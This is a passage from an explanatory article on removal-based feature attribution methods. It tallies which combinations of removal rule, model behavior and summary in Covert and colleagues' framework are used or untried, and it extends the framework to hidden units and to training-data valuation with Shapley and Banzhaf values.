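| Surrogate | | | | L2X, REAL-X (loss against output) |
| Missingness during training | | | | INVASE (loss averaged over labels) |
| Separate models | IME (2009); Shapley Net Effects, SPVIM (dataset loss) | Feature ablation (dataset loss) | Univariate predictors (dataset loss) | |

The 14 removal rules, 6 behaviors and 8 summaries allow 672 combinations. Covert and colleagues don't say how many of these the existing methods use, but their list contains 27 distinct combinations, or 4%. The exact number depends on details such as whether Shapley Net Effects, which uses only linear models, counts as a separate combination.

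The 27 methods have many choices in common. Ten use the Shapley value, and 16 explain the prediction. Six use conditional removal, which is the most common removal rule. Many methods differ from another in only one choice. SHAP differs from QII only in its removal rule, from LossSHAP only in the behavior it explains, and from PredDiff only in its summary. SAGE likewise differs in one choice from each of SPVIM, SHAP and the conditional permutation test. INVASE is the most isolated method, differing from every other in at least two choices.

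The 672 combinations are not all distinct. Replacing features with zeros is a special case of replacing them with default values, and LIME's additive model can reproduce several other summaries with the right kernel. If a classifier outputs the true probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, averaging the loss over possible labels is also the same as measuring it against the model's own output. This holds for both a single input and the whole dataset, so in this case the six behaviors reduce to four and the 672 combinations to 448.

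### Which empty combinations are worth trying

The 645 unused combinations in Covert and colleagues' grid vary in how viable they are, although they wrote that every empty position represents a viable new method.

Some of the apparently untried combinations already exist under other names. Choosing a small subset of features that minimizes the loss over a dataset is ordinary feature selection. Covert and colleagues make this connection, which covers 14 combinations, one for each removal rule. Other combinations appear untried because the list omits existing methods. Sundararajan and Najmi had already proposed Shapley values with a fixed baseline in 2019. Partial dependence plots and M plots match, up to a constant, the combinations that add one feature under marginal and conditional removal, respectively.

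**Others look unpromising.** Forty-two would select features by the loss against the true label, which risks the leakage in the flu example. Another 32 would use blurred or extended pixels to measure the loss over a whole dataset. A global score for one pixel means little in ordinary photographs, because the same position can show a dog's ear in one picture and sky in the next.

LIME's rule for tabular data also combines badly with Shapley values. To remove housing status, the rule changes owners to renters and renters to owners. If a lender considers only housing status and approves owners with probability 0.8 and renters with probability 0.5, an owner scores +0.3 and a renter scores −0.3. The owner's score is measured from 0.5 and the renter's from 0.8, so the scores don't show how either applicant compares with the average applicant.

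A few untried combinations seem worth trying. For example, none of the 26 methods combines joint marginal removal with feature selection. For the fire alarm, marginal removal with the Masking Model's partition would select both detectors and leave out the light, which is what an engineer needs. The Masking Model selects the same features by setting features to zero, but tabular data often has no neutral value. Marginal removal wouldn't need one, though it would still create unrealistic inputs.

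Another gap is the Shapley value, for one input, of the loss measured against the model's own output. Averaging these scores over a dataset gives Shapley Effects, as averaging LossSHAP scores gives SAGE, but the list contains no local version. It would show which features moved the model towards its final answer and which moved it away. When only the hall detector goes off, for example, the silent kitchen detector moves the model away from its final answer. The method needs no labels, so a bank could use it on new loans years before learning who defaults.

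### What researchers have added since 2021

The 80-method experiment tested dozens of untried combinations, mainly to compare them. Later methods have more often sped up known combinations or added options to the framework's lists of choices.

FastSHAP and ViT Shapley belong to the first group. FastSHAP trains a network to output Shapley values in a single pass, and ViT Shapley does this for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Researchers had already paired a surrogate with the Shapley value in 2020, as Covert and colleagues note, so the main gain was speed. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) follows REAL-X closely but selects features in groups. It also describes RB-AEM, an extension of REAL-X that discourages selecting isolated pixels.

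Banzhaf values add a ninth summary to the original eight. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 text method that uses them. Watson and colleagues track entropy, which is a seventh behavior. ContextCite deletes sentences from a prompt, a removal rule that isn't on the original list.

*Hide&Seek* comes closest to using an untried combination. It draws replacement values from the product of marginals, tracks the same model behavior as INVASE, and searches for a small, informative set of features. The match is imperfect because the predictor is also trained on the altered inputs, and because the method mixes real and random values instead of removing whole features.

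GRAIL, the method that regenerates parts of a heartbeat, combines a generator with Owen values. Its groups are the heartbeat's recognized regions, so the scores for the height and width of a spike add up to the score for that region. Menadjiev and colleagues also include patient data such as age and sex as players, on the same log-odds scale as the signal, so a cardiologist can see whether a diagnosis rests more on the heartbeat or on the patient's age. Another version handles heartbeats whose regions nobody has marked. It trains a selector in the style of REAL-X to find the regions, using the generator to fill in the hidden parts. This version therefore uses one summary to define the features and a second to score them, which a single triple of choices can't express.

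### Removing model components and training examples

The framework allows the players, meaning the things a method removes, to be something other than input features. Covert and colleagues point out that removal can explain any function that accepts missing inputs, including functions outside machine learning. They also suggest explaining a hidden layer, or any other step in a network's computation, by removing input features and measuring the effect on that layer or step. A researcher can also remove hidden units and measure the effect on the prediction.

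Removing a hidden unit requires a substitute value, just as removing a feature does. The researcher can set the unit's activity to zero, to its average, or to the value it had on another input. These options correspond to zeros, mean replacement and marginal removal for features. Zero is not a neutral value for a hidden unit, just as it is not for a patient's age. If a unit's activity is usually close to 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers a signal they rarely receive. Removing one unit at a time can also miss redundant units, as it does with redundant features.

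Training examples can also be players. For a subset $S$ of the training set $D$, let $u(S)$ be the accuracy of a model trained only on $S$. The Shapley value then divides the accuracy among the examples, an approach known as Data Shapley. Removed examples need no substitute, because a training algorithm can run on fewer examples. But the method is computationally demanding, since every value of $u$ requires another training run. For 1,000 examples, even removing one at a time takes 1,001 runs, including one on the full set.

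Training is also random, so two runs on the same examples can give different accuracies. If removing one record changes the accuracy by 0.01% and repeated runs differ by 0.5%, a remove-one score is mostly noise. The Banzhaf value's low spectral norm is most useful in this situation, which is why Wang and Jia recommended it for valuing training data. Their argument concerns noise in $u$, so it doesn't help with the choice of test cases. A record of a rare disease could be worthless if $u$ measures accuracy on typical patients, and among the most valuable if the test set contains many people with that disease.
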